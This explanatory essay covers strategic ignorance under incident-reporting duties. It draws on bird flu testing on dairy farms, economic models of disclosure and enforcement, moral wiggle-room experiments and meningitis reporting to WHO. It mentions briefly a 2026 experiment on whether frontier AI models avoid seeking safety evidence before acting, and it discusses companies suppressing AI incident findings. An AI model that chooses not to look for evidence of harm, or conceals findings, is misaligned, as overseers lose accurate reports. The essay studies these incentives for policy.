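# Strategic ignorance and the duty to report incidents

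## How a duty to report can discourage looking

Strategic ignorance means choosing not to learn something because knowing it would bring a disadvantage or a duty. It is a persistent problem for laws that rely on people to report their own bad news, such as a disease outbreak, a chemical that turns out to be toxic or an accident with an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Many of these laws cover only what people know, so a person or company that would lose by reporting can sometimes stay within the law by not finding out.

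By the summer of 2024, bird flu had been spreading through American dairy herds since at least March. A farmer with several feverish cows and less milk than usual could send a milk sample to a laboratory or wait. A positive test could keep the farm from selling milk or cattle for weeks, according to Reuters' *US undercounts bird flu in cattle as farmers shun testing* (2024). The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) offered to pay for veterinary care and 90 per cent of lost milk production, but people in the trade told Reuters that government money did not offset what farmers expected to lose. If the farmer waited, the herd would most likely recover and nobody would have a result to act on. An Ohio cattle veterinarian quoted an old adage to Reuters: "the cure for fever is don't take a temperature." A USDA order of December 6, 2024 removed much of the choice by requiring anyone who sends or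 holds milk for pasteurization to provide raw samples for influenza testing.

Without a duty to report, a test is worth whatever the farmer can do with the result, such as separating the sick cows from the rest. A duty to report adds a loss if the result is positive, so the test is worth less to the farmer but costs the same. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) formally models the same problem among manufacturers. A firm that must disclose what it learns about the dangers of its products has less reason to study them. If the duty discourages enough research, it defeats its own purpose, because firms will have little to disclose.

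Whoever looks hardest can be penalized even when nobody is hiding anything. The rate of blood clots after surgery is a common public measure of hospital quality. As *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (2013) explains, a hospital whose doctors order more scans finds more clots and so gets a worse score.

Reporting duties can still be useful. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) notes that the share of cases reported is often higher where the law requires a report. A likely reason is that a doctor loses little by notifying a health agency of a patient's salmonella, whereas the dairy farmer would be reporting on the farm's own herd. The incentive to stay ignorant is strongest when whoever must report would also bear the losses that follow.

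### The parts of a reporting rule

A reporting duty is a legal or treaty obligation to tell an authority or another state about an event. Its knowledge trigger is the wording that specifies what a party must know or believe before the duty begins. Triggers such as "knows", "has reason to believe" and "has determined" differ in how much a party can leave unknown without coming under the duty.

When a duty to report depends on a party's own formal finding, that party has a lot of control over whether it must report. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which proposes that states give notice of certain offensive military uses of AI, raises this objection to its own scheme. If the duty starts when a government determines internally that a case meets the threshold, the government can avoid giving notice by never making that determination. The paper proposes attaching the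 duty instead to the authorisation of a deployment, which has to happen anyway if the government wants to use the system.

Independent detection is the discovery of an event by someone other than the party that would have to report it. In the spring of 2024, farmers could still decide whether to test for bird flu. *Bird flu outbreak in dairy cows fails to deter US raw milk sellers* (Baertlein, Steenhuysen and Polansek, 2024) reported that a nationwide survey of pasteurized milk that spring found particles of the virus in about 20 per cent of samples. Since February 2026, the Minnesota Department of Agriculture has sampled milk silos at processing plants instead of individual farms, so the test doesn't depend on a farmer's decision. The more likely independent detection is, the less anyone gains by staying ignorant, because the news is more likely to come out anyway.

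So far, rules about AI rarely require one actor to report on another. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that every reporting obligation in its survey requires a single actor to report on what it controls, such as a provider on its own model or a public body on itself.

Some writers use "strategic ignorance" in a wider sense. The sociologist Linsey McGoey told New Humanist, a British magazine, that she uses it to mean an ability to exploit unknowns to gain or keep power, and that economists and psychologists more often mean a person's avoidance of inconvenient facts. McGoey's sense covers a company that hides facts from its customers or regulator. Such a company may know everything itself, in which case the problem with a reporting duty is enforcement. The narrower sense covers a harder case for such a duty, in which the party that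 must report doesn't know what happened because it has avoided finding out.

### Four explanations for silence

Suppose the state agriculture office has received no report from the farm. The farmer may have chosen strategic ignorance, skipping the test to avoid the consequences of a positive result. But there are three other possible explanations for the missing report.

The farmer may have skipped the test because it costs money or seems pointless. A Kansas dairy farmer told Reuters that plenty of farmers did not believe in the outbreak at all, and someone who thinks there is nothing to find needs no other reason to skip the test. Similar cases are common in human medicine. Gibbons and colleagues list patients who stay at home because their symptoms are mild, doctors whose budgets limit the tests they can order, and staff who do not know which test to ask for.

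The farmer may also have looked but missed the problem because of a poor sample or a weak test. This happens to well-equipped organisations too. *Deviant Machines* (2026) mentions that the first scan by Anthropic, an AI company, missed one of four incidents.

The farmer may instead have known of a reportable event and not reported it, which is concealment rather than ignorance. A Colorado farmer told Reuters that both his dairies had the virus and that he did not notify the state because he wanted to handle it privately.

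The differences matter because a remedy for one reason for not looking can have no effect on another, or make it worse. Free tests help a farmer who was put off by the price, but not one who dreads the result. A heavier fine for concealment makes it riskier to know about a problem, so some people may choose not to find out. Polinsky and Shavell point out that liability for nondisclosure weakens the incentive to investigate, just as the duty to disclose does.

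### Where a party can stop

Refusing to look is only the simplest way to stay ignorant. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, a survey of research in economics and psychology, describe people who have the information in front of them and turn their attention elsewhere, forget it, or decline to draw the obvious conclusion. An organisation can stop at any of several steps between an event and a report:

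- Not collecting data. The farmer never draws the milk sample.
- Not keeping it. A company can set its logs to delete themselves after a month, before anybody has a reason to read them.
- Not analysing it. NPR (2024), the American public radio network, bought raw milk and sent it to an approved laboratory, which asked the farms for permission to test it for bird flu and left it untested when they refused.
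- Not following up an anomaly. Managers at Karolinska, a Swedish medical university and its hospital, received repeated warnings about the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini and for five years failed to take them seriously, as Essén and Alvesson (2026), in *Juggling Ambiguity in Sustained Ignoring Work*, recount.
- Not writing down a conclusion. Lawyers who advise companies on cyberattacks told Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, that they tried to prevent written risk assessments showing glaring weaknesses, which an opponent could later use in court.

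The further down this list a party stops, the more it already knows, and the less accurate it is to call it ignorant. A manager who has read five warnings and ordered no inquiry may lack proof but has grounds for suspicion. Courts sometimes treat deliberate avoidance of a strongly suspected fact as knowledge of it, under a doctrine called wilful blindness.

The habit of keeping conclusions off paper may well carry over to AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI systems, describes companies suppressing forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence. Its evidence comes from cyber insurance, but it finds no reason to expect AI to be different.

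### Why motive is hard to prove

Outsiders can see what a party did but have to infer why. Golman and colleagues count avoidance as "active" only if a person knows that the information is available and would avoid it even if it were free. The second condition is hard to verify because getting information nearly always takes money or at least time. Someone who skips an expensive medical test may dislike the price, the answer, or both, and may use the price as an excuse, even in private. Farms and ministries seldom allow a clean comparison, but an experimenter can set the price at zero and vary the duty separately, as *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) did with AI models.

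Groups complicate this further because one person can choose ignorance for others. Kornhauser's *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance* gives the example of a double-blind drug trial, in which the experimenter decides that doctors and patients will not know who received the drug. In the same way, a director who cuts a monitoring budget can leave a whole department honestly unaware. Kornhauser also asks whether a student who fills her timetable with psychology and economics has chosen to be ignorant of physics. The same question arises when a company spends its testing budget on one hazard and never gets to another, and its accounts will not show whether it chose not to know about the second.

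The reasons for ignoring warnings can also change over time. Essén and Alvesson collected 5,793 pages of documents on the Karolinska affair but could not tell from them how the managers had justified their inaction to themselves, so they turned to interviews. They treat such ignoring as often improvised and reactive, with reasons that change as the warnings change, and mixed with some genuine fact-finding. Looking for a single settled plan not to know would miss much of what happened at Karolinska.

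### Three tests

Dartmouth College's summary of "Forensic Economics", a 2012 survey by its professor Eric Zitzewitz, describes several methods economists use to detect behaviour that people will not admit to. In one example, ski resorts report more snowfall than government weather stations do, and the difference grows at weekends, particularly at resorts within driving distance of a big city. Comparing two records of the same thing exposes a discrepancy, and checking whether it is larger where there is more money to be made helps explain it. The same approach, with testimony added, yields three questions for any suspected case of strategic ignorance.

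One way to test whether a duty to report discourages looking is to see whether people look less after the duty is introduced or becomes more burdensome. Counting tests ordered or monitors running is a better measure of this than counting findings, because a drop in findings might only mean that there was less to find. If testing fell soon after a new duty arrived and the price of a test stayed the same, price does not explain the fall. Other things may have changed in the same month, so a good comparison needs a similar group that the duty did not cover.

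People do not always avoid a test when a positive result would have unwelcome consequences. In *Testing for COVID-19*, Thunström, Ashworth and colleagues (2020) asked 897 Americans early in the pandemic whether they would take a free test. They told one group that authorities were urging people who tested positive to isolate at home for 14 days, and told the other that isolation might be at a special site. About 70 per cent said they would take the test, and the prospect of leaving home made no detectable difference. People who met many others each day, and so would have to give up more contacts, were if anything more willing. The question was hypothetical and isolation was only a recommendation, so the result does not easily apply to a farm facing weeks without sales.

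If independent detection finds more events than the parties reported, some events went unreported, but the gap doesn't show why. Gibbons and colleagues give an example with 1,000 reported infections. If 90 per cent of infections cause symptoms, 60 per cent of people with symptoms see a doctor, and 55 per cent of the infected people who see a doctor end up in the statistics, the true number is about 3,300. The roughly 2,300 missing infections could all have gone unreported without anyone wishing not to know. A gap is better evidence of motive when it widens with the stakes, as the snowfall gap does at weekends.

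Direct testimony about motive can come from interviews, internal messages and court evidence, though few people have a reason to volunteer it. An admission about one's own conduct is stronger evidence than an opinion about someone else's. Many of the people Reuters quoted were veterinarians and academics describing what farmers do, and they cited disbelief and distrust of officials as well as fear of losing money. Such statements can show that some farmers preferred not to know, but not how many did, or how much of the missing testing resulted from that preference.

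## What economic models and laboratory experiments show

A company that may have a hazard on its hands, such as a contaminated product, can look and report what it finds, look and conceal it, or not look. A small calculation shows how the choice depends on penalties. It uses seven quantities, with money in thousands of dollars:

- p, the probability that the hazard exists: 0.1
- t, the cost of looking: 1
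- B, the benefit to the company of finding the hazard and fixing it: 20
- R, the loss that follows once the authorities know, for instance from a recall: 50
- q, the probability of independent detection if the company doesn't report: 0.2
- Fc, the extra penalty if outsiders discover the hazard and the company had concealed it
- Fu, the extra penalty if outsiders discover the hazard and the company had not looked

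Suppose a company has no duty to report and can pay 1 to look for a hazard. It finds one a tenth of the time, and fixing it is worth 20. On average, looking is worth 0.1 × 20 − 1 = +1 and not looking is worth 0, so the company looks.

Now add a duty to report, with a penalty of 30 for concealment and none for not looking. The average results become:

- Look and report: −t + p(B − R) = −1 + 0.1 × (20 − 50) = −4
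- Look and conceal: −t + p[B − q(R + Fc)] = −1 + 0.1 × (20 − 0.2 × 80) = −0.6
- Not look: −pq(R + Fu) = −0.1 × 0.2 × 50 = −1

The company looks, quietly fixes whatever it finds and tells nobody.

A legislator might respond with a heavier penalty for concealment, but this can discourage companies from looking for hazards. Once Fc passes 200, a company that has found a hazard does better to report it, because a one-in-five chance of losing more than 250 is worse than a certain loss of 50. But the company decides whether to look before it has anything to report. With Fc at 250, a company that looks will report any hazard it finds and average −4, while not looking still costs only 1, so the company doesn't look. It would already have stopped looking when Fc passed 50, because concealment then became a worse bet than ignorance.

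Raising the penalty for concealment (Fc) from 30 to 250 produces no reports and leaves the hazards in place. The company finds and fixes all of them when Fc is 30, but when Fc is 250, outsiders discover a fifth and nobody finds the rest. Harsher penalties for concealment alone can lead a company to stop looking for hazards instead of finding and hiding them.

A penalty for not looking can make looking and reporting the company's best choice. With Fu at 200, the expected loss from ignorance is 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 200 = 5, compared with 4 for looking and reporting. The switch comes when Fu passes 150, but only if the penalty for concealment is also heavy. With Fc back at 30, the company would look and conceal.

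| Rule | Look and report | Look and conceal | Not look | The company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | n/a | +1 (nothing to conceal) | 0 | Looks |
| Duty, Fc = 30, Fu = 0 | −4 | −0.6 | −1 | Looks and conceals |
| Duty, Fc = 100, Fu = 0 | −4 | −2 | −1 | Doesn't look |
| Duty, Fc = 250, Fu = 0 | −4 | −5 | −1 | Doesn't look |
| Duty, Fc = 30, Fu = 200 | −4 | −0.6 | −5 | Looks and conceals |
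| Duty, Fc = 250, Fu = 200 | −4 | −5 | −5 | Looks and reports |

Legal penalties for not looking, which a later section covers, are one way to get this company to report hazards. Without them, and with Fc still at 250, the company looks and reports if the loss from a report falls below 12.5, or if outsiders would discover more than 80 per cent of unreported hazards. Making the test free does not help, because looking and reporting would then come to −3, which is still worse than −1.

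### What the calculation assumes

The most important assumption is that a company can conceal a hazard and still fix it. Some repairs would reveal the hazard, as slaughtering part of a herd might. If concealing the hazard means leaving it unfixed, looking and concealing yields −2 even with no penalty, so the company would rather not look than look and conceal what it finds.

The calculation also assumes that outsiders who discover a hazard can tell whether the company knew about it. If they can't, a company that looked and kept quiet can pass for one that never looked. It then pays Fu instead of Fc, so the heavy penalty for concealment is never applied. This gives companies another reason not to write down their conclusions.

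Other assumptions are less realistic but affect the result less. The model assumes that the test is never wrong, that the company knows all the probabilities and cares only about its average gain or loss, and that fixing a hazard doesn't make it harder for outsiders to discover. It also assumes that, without a duty to report, the company loses nothing when outsiders discover a hazard. If it lost the full 50, it would still look, because its average payoff would be 0 from looking and −1 from not looking.

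The calculation also assigns no value to a clean result, which is wrong for many products. Suppose proof of safety would bring in extra sales worth 4. Nine tests in ten come back clean, so the expected payoff from looking and reporting rises from −4 to −0.4, and the company tests even with no penalty for ignorance.

### When good news sells

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers care about safety. Firms do not initially know how harmful their products are but can pay to find out, at a cost that varies from firm to firm. A firm that must publish whatever it learns still gains from testing, because good results add more to its profit than bad results take away. It gains more if it may withhold bad results. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of a firm that discloses nothing, because it may not have tested.

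Either a duty to disclose or freedom to keep quiet can be better for the public. A duty to disclose gives customers everything that firms know. Freedom to keep quiet leads more firms to test, and those with good results publish them, so customers hear about more of the safe products but still don't hear about the dangerous ones. Which rule is better depends on what tests cost and on how much customers would change what they buy in response to the results.

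In the model, requiring firms to publish risk information makes no difference under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Customers who expect full compensation have no reason to care about the information. The firm can still use it to build the cost of expected harm into its price. Under a negligence rule, where a careful firm pays nothing, the original problem returns.

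Regulators could respond by ordering firms to test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a duty to disclose would be the better rule if regulators could control testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame but not whether the smoke was toxic. Regulators also can't see what a test would cost a particular firm, so they can't easily judge which tests are worth ordering.

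Firms that do test can choose a test from which they learn little. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, studied sellers who choose which test to take and whether to show the result. These sellers tend to choose simple pass/fail tests that are too easy to pass. Prices would reflect quality better if a regulator set a minimum standard for the test. They also found that secrecy about the choice of test keeps sellers testing. If buyers could see which test a seller had taken, or that it had taken none, the seller would rather skip a costly test.

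Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that people who may keep quiet about what they learn before a sale have more incentive to investigate than is good for society. Some of what they learn, which Shavell calls foreknowledge, can help one side get a better price without making the item more valuable. Shavell therefore favours a duty to disclose for sellers, but not always for buyers, who may not look for useful information if they have to share it. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, however, concludes that a duty to disclose no longer gives the best possible outcome if sellers already know more than buyers before they investigate. Finding a hazard that somebody can fix does create value, so excessive investigation is much less of a concern there.

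### Outbreaks and trade sanctions

Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, modelled outbreak reporting as a game between a country, its trading partners and the World Health Organization (WHO). The country first decides how much to spend on surveillance and then, if it detects an outbreak, whether to report it. A report brings medical aid from WHO, which lowers the chance of a full epidemic, but also trade sanctions from other countries, which want to keep the disease out.

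The country reports if

S ≤ [p₁(0) − p₁(c)] × y

where S is the cost of the sanctions, y is the toll of an epidemic at home, and p₁ is the chance that the outbreak becomes an epidemic, either with no aid or with aid c. In words, the sanctions must cost less than the expected deaths that the aid prevents. The wider that margin, the more the country spends on surveillance in the first place. Sanctions can easily be too large for this. Peru's neighbours banned its food after it reported cholera in 1991, and it lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity.

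Better diagnostic tests can make outcomes worse in this model. A more accurate test makes a report more convincing, so trading partners respond with heavier sanctions. It also makes silence more reassuring, so they relax restrictions they had imposed out of suspicion. Both changes give the country less reason to report outbreaks, and so less reason to look for them. In an earlier version of the paper, Malani and Laxminarayan found that expected deaths could rise as a result. In the published version, *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2011), they concluded more cautiously, saying only that better detection may fail to promote disclosure.

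Sanctions that begin before any report have the opposite effect. A country that is already losing trade because others suspect an outbreak has less left to lose by confirming one. The same happens in the worked example if the company loses 40 of the 50 to suspicion whatever it does, so that a report costs only 10 more. Excluding the 40, looking and reporting comes to 0 and not looking comes to −0.2. The company therefore looks and reports with Fc at 250, even without a fine for ignorance.

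Suspicion can prompt countries to report outbreaks, but it also hurts countries that have none. These countries can't easily clear themselves because negative test results are easy to fake. In an earlier version of the paper, Laxminarayan and Malani (2006) proposed that WHO offer to verify negative results. Countries at low risk would accept first, which would make the rest look riskier. That would push the countries with the next-lowest risk to accept, and so on until only those at highest risk still refused.

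According to the 2006 version, the more direct remedies are unlikely to work well. WHO cannot confirm that a country failed to report an outbreak until the outbreak has become an epidemic, and by then a further penalty adds little to what the country has already suffered. So Fc, which a legislator can set at 250 for a company, may be close to zero for a government. Subsidies for surveillance mostly replace money the country would have spent anyway. If WHO pays them only to countries that report, they give a country a further reason to cut its own surveillance.

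All of this assumes that a country needs outside help to control an outbreak. Malani and Laxminarayan note that a country with its own means of control would keep looking for outbreaks even if it never meant to report them, like the company with the quiet repair. The models don't show how many governments are in either position. The meningitis data in the next section give one way to check whether governments look less when a report would hurt them.

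### Clinical trials

Drug companies have often published favourable trials and withheld the others, and campaigners have called for strict enforcement of the rules that require publication. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, examined how strict enforcement would affect the number of trials. In their model, a company can pay for a trial that may show the product is good, show it is harmful or be inconclusive. If the company publishes nothing, an agency runs its own checks. If the agency finds that the product is harmful, it also learns whether the company knew, and fines the company if it did.

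Stricter enforcement makes the company report its trial results more honestly, but it can also discourage the company from running trials. As in the worked example, even a fine too small to stop the company from hiding bad results lowers the most it would pay for a trial, because some of those results will lead to a fine. Once the fine is large enough to ensure honest reporting, raising it further doesn't affect testing, because the company never has to pay it.

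Dahm and colleagues also found that inspection makes a company's silence more profitable, whether the company is hiding a bad trial or never ran one. The worked example leaves this effect out. If people know that an agency is checking and has found nothing, they are more willing to trust a product whose maker has published nothing. More frequent inspection can therefore require a larger fine to keep companies honest, contrary to the usual advice that a heavy fine can replace frequent inspection.

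Dahm and colleagues give a numerical example of two companies in separate markets under the same enforcement policy. With a fine of 990 and a 34 per cent chance of detection, one company publishes all its results and the other hides the bad ones. Total welfare, which is profits and benefits to customers minus side effects and inspection costs, is 1,227. Raising the fine to 1,000 and the chance of detection to 36 per cent stops the hiding. But it also makes the second company's customers just trusting enough to buy without seeing a trial, so that company stops testing and welfare falls to 933. Such a small change causes such a large drop only with carefully chosen numbers. Dahm and colleagues say that enforcement often did good in the examples they explored, and they don't estimate how often stricter enforcement lowers welfare.

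Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, showed that openness can discourage testing of drugs already on the market, even when tests are free. The company and the regulator both want to withdraw a drug that is certainly unsafe, but the regulator is more cautious. Suppose a drug is 90 per cent likely to be safe. The regulator would withdraw it if that probability fell below 80 per cent, and the company only if it fell below 20 per cent.

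If the regulator sees every result, the company may stop testing once the estimate has slipped to 80 per cent. Another study might prove the drug dangerous, in which case both sides would want it withdrawn. But it might instead produce weaker bad news, enough for the regulator to withdraw the drug but not enough to persuade the company. If the company can test in private, it has no reason to stop. It withholds weak bad news but discloses proof of danger, because it doesn't want to sell a drug it knows is dangerous either. The regulator therefore learns about some dangerous drugs that would otherwise have gone undetected. It loses nothing on the others, because they would have stayed on the market under open testing too.

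Hidden testing helps the regulator only if the company and the regulator disagree a lot and the regulator is willing to keep the drug on the market on the evidence so far. If they disagree only a little, the company runs every test whether or not it must report the results, and secrecy just lets it hide results that the regulator could have used. The company must also have some reason of its own, such as liability or reputation, to withdraw a dangerous product. A company that didn't care about safety would run no further tests in private once the regulator was satisfied.

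Where hidden testing does help, Herresthal found that partial openness would be even better for the regulator. The regulator would see the company's findings with some probability, low enough that the company keeps testing. The more the two disagree, the lower that probability has to be. This is hard to turn into a rule, because the regulator would need to know how much risk the company will accept, and the company has little reason to be frank about it.

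### People who prefer not to know

The parties in these models avoid information because of what other people would do with it. Laboratory experiments suggest that many people also avoid information when nobody will punish them and the only drawback of knowing is an uneasy conscience.

The best-known experiment is in Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2006). In the ordinary version of the game, a participant chooses between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each of them. In the hidden version, participants could see their own $6 or $5 but not what the stranger would get. Taking the $6 might leave the stranger with $1, or with $5, which would make it the better choice for both of them. Participants could find out which for free by clicking a button. Forty-four per cent never clicked, according to Grossman and Hua's *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*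 (2025), a review of later work on this game.

People behaved less generously in the hidden version. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people who shared in the ordinary version did so mainly because they disliked appearing unfair to others or to themselves. Staying ignorant let them take the larger sum without knowing whether it hurt anyone. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) repeated the experiment under double-blind conditions and confirmed the result, so embarrassment in front of the experimenter is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

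The finding has held up well. Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variations of the game and found that 40 per cent avoided easily obtainable information about how their choice would affect others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they were given it. Grossman and Hua pooled 14 published studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 people, or 45 per cent, stayed ignorant.

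The share of participants who chose ignorance ranged from 16 to 73 per cent across studies, and small differences in set-up explain some of the variation. In one experiment, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose actively whether to see the stranger's payoff, and fell further when they were shown it unless they opted out. People also avoided the information less when it cost less to get or when fairness cost them less, as an economist would expect. Other results are harder to explain. Putting the decisions about looking and about money on separate screens greatly reduced ignorance in one study but made almost no difference in another. Some samples showed no effect.

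Not everybody who skips the button is making an excuse. Grossman and Hua think inattention and limited memory may explain a sizable portion of the ignorance. Even when the information is free, somebody may skip it because they weren't thinking about it.

The 40 per cent comes from a basic game with no reporting duty and no fine for concealment, in which the participant gives up a dollar at most by being fair. It therefore doesn't estimate the share of companies or ministries that would avoid a test. A legal duty might make ignorance more attractive by making knowledge more burdensome, or it might persuade people that they ought to look. The basic game can't show which would happen, because it varies only whether people can see the consequences of their choice.

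Organisations also divide up decisions that the participant in the game makes alone. This could make ignorance easier to sustain, because, as *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out, people hold on to a biased belief far more easily when all their peers share it. But it could also make ignorance harder to sustain, since a technician whose job is to run tests may have no stake in the results. The default also affects behaviour, and in an organisation somebody chooses it. A company can keep its monitors on unless someone switches them off, or keep them off until someone asks for them. We can't learn from experiments on individuals which it will choose when the law makes the results reportable.

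## Governments that count outbreaks: meningitis and Covid-19

A government that reports an epidemic may lose trade and tourists within days, and the outbreak models predict that some governments will respond by reducing surveillance. Governments' main duty to report comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country. WHO's member states rewrote the Regulations in 2005, after the SARS epidemic showed how much harm a late report could do. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* recounts that China's health ministry reported 300 cases of SARS to WHO on February 11, 2003, and later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun the previous November. The disease spread to 29 countries and infected more than 8,000 people.

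### What the Regulations require

A government must assess whether a disease event on its territory is serious, is unusual, could spread abroad, or is likely to bring restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, it must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The prospect of restrictions, which gives a government a reason to keep quiet, can therefore also help trigger the duty to report.

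The duty to report begins once a government has assessed an event, so a government can delay reporting by delaying the assessment. That would breach its duty to assess, but outsiders would struggle to tell a deliberately postponed assessment from a slow one. When a government has too little information to answer the assessment questions, the Regulations say only that it should keep WHO advised and consult it.

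Each country has a separate duty to build the capacity to detect, assess and report outbreaks within five years of joining, with extensions of up to four more years. This is only part of a duty to monitor. It requires a working surveillance system but doesn't set how many samples laboratories must test, so a country can have a good laboratory and send it very few samples.

WHO's overview *International Health Regulations* explains that countries must also verify events that WHO has heard about from unofficial sources, and must send a first reply within 24 hours. If a government then refuses WHO's help and the risk is serious enough, WHO should tell other countries what it knows. Countries must also tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, when infected travellers or contaminated goods reveal a danger in another country. These rules make independent detection more likely. So do wide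 internet access and a free press, which may be one reason reporting delays tend to be shorter in countries that have them.

A government that breaks these rules faces no fine. The global health lawyer Lawrence Gostin told Green (2022), in *Will whoever identifies the next COVID-19 variant be punished for it?*, that little prevents countries from withholding what they know about the pathogens within their borders. Amendments that took effect on September 19, 2025 don't change this. They make the required capacities more specific and give WHO a larger role in getting vaccines and other health products to countries during an emergency. They also set up a committee to help countries carry out the rules, but it cannot punish anyone. WHO lists 182 of 196 parties under the amended text. Eleven countries, including the United States, rejected it, seven of them because their parliaments had not yet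 approved it.

### Meningitis reports from 54 African countries

The best evidence on how governments respond to these incentives comes from meningitis in Africa, where two decisions made abroad changed the consequences of reporting an outbreak. In 1988, a year after an outbreak at the Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia made vaccination compulsory for pilgrims. The vaccine cost $55, more than many pilgrims could afford. Saudi officials did not enforce the rule strictly, but they reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where meningitis was endemic. A government that reported cases could therefore make the pilgrimage harder for its own citizens.

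The second change, by contrast, gave countries something to gain from reporting outbreaks. After a large epidemic in 1996, WHO formed an international group to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that could show that weekly cases in the affected districts had crossed an epidemic threshold.

Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, collected the meningitis counts that 54 African countries sent to WHO between 1966 and 2002. Their regressions cover the years from 1980, for which they also had measles figures. They treated a country as reporting in a given year if it reported at least one case, and coded the change from the previous year as +1 if the country started reporting, −1 if it stopped and 0 if nothing changed. They used country fixed effects to allow each country its own underlying trend, so that lasting differences between countries would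 not distort the results. They left out 1988 and 1996 because the new policies began partway through those years.

The table shows how much faster or slower the share of countries reporting grew than in 1980–87. The figures are in percentage points per year, with standard errors in brackets.

| Period | Meningitis | Measles | Meningitis relative to measles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–95, after the Hajj requirement | −5.0 (1.7) | −1.6 (1.3) | −3.4 (2.1) |
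| 1997–2002, with vaccine supply | +6.2 (1.8) | −0.4 (1.0) | +6.6 (2.0) |

The number of countries reporting meningitis showed almost no trend before 1988. Under the Hajj requirement, about three of the 54 countries stopped reporting each year, and about three started each year once they could get vaccine by reporting. Measles reporting did not change significantly in either period, which makes a general decline and recovery in African health statistics a less likely explanation.

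The rise is better established than the fall. Measured against measles, the fall shrinks to 3.4 points and is significant only at the 10 per cent level, while the rise remains robust. Comparing the yearly changes without the regression gives a similar result (p = 0.09 for the fall). The number of countries reporting also peaked in 1987, the year of the Hajj outbreak, so part of the fall may just reflect a return to fewer outbreaks.

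The countries that stopped reporting were mostly those with little meningitis to report. Twenty-one of the 54 countries lie in the "meningitis belt", where epidemics have long been common. In 1966–79 each reported about 1,370 cases a year on average, compared with 300 in the other countries. After 1988 reporting fell sharply outside the belt and much less inside it, and the total number of cases reported across Africa did not fall significantly. Laxminarayan and colleagues suggest that Saudi officials would not have believed a country with a long record of epidemics that suddenly claimed to have none, whereas a country with a few dozen cases could stop reporting them without arousing suspicion.

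The fall was also larger in Muslim countries (5.4 points) than in others (2.4 points), as one would expect if the Hajj was the cause. But the comparison is weak because the study counts a country as Muslim if more than 1 per cent of its people are Muslim, which leaves only six countries in the other group.

There may have been less meningitis after 1988 because more pilgrims had been vaccinated. Laxminarayan and colleagues reply that vaccination should then have reduced reporting in the worst-affected countries too. This isn't a strong argument, because a country whose cases fall from 1,000 to 500 still counts as reporting, while one whose cases fall from three to none does not. Their better argument is that if vaccines explained the change in reporting, the large supplies that arrived after 1996 should have reduced reports, but reports rose.

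WHO also introduced a standard method for reporting meningitis when it set up the vaccine supply, which probably explains some of the increase. But Laxminarayan and colleagues expected better procedures to help most inside the belt, and the increase was larger outside it. They caution that this kind of study cannot prove cause and effect.

Even if incentives did cause both changes, the study doesn't show how a legal duty affects reporting. Until the 2005 revision, the Regulations required governments to report only a few named diseases, such as cholera, plague and yellow fever, and meningitis wasn't one of them. In 1988 and 1996, the advantages or disadvantages of reporting it changed.

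### Why the counts can't show who stopped looking

A country that reported no meningitis in 1990 may have had none. Alternatively, its clinics may have stopped taking the spinal fluid samples that confirm the disease, their reports of cases may never have reached the capital, or the health ministry may have had the figures and sent WHO nothing. All four possibilities appear as zero in WHO's data. Telling them apart would take a record of how many samples each country tested, which the study doesn't have.

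To qualify for vaccine, a country had to count cases weekly in each affected district, so at least some of the rise after 1996 probably came from increased surveillance. Laxminarayan and colleagues say that the scheme sped up improvements in surveillance. There is no similar evidence to help explain the fall after 1988.

They nevertheless conclude that a country with few incentives to report will not run effective surveillance. Malani and Laxminarayan's model predicts this, but the meningitis counts don't test it. The National Research Council's *Sustaining Global Surveillance and Response to Emerging Zoonotic Diseases* (2009) likewise judged that countries fearing sanctions were likely to spend less on surveillance. The claim is plausible, but the two statements are not independent evidence for it, because the Council's report cited earlier work by Laxminarayan in support.

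Other research finds that governments are sometimes unwilling to report outbreaks, but does not show that they avoid detecting them. *Concealing Disease* analysed how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 and found that both unwillingness and inability led to delays. The National Research Council gives examples in which officials plainly knew that people were ill. Indian authorities reported a cholera outbreak as gastroenteritis, and several Caribbean countries described dengue as a "viral fever" for fear of losing tourists. Such vague labels fall between ignorance and concealment, particularly if nobody orders the laboratory test that would identify the disease.

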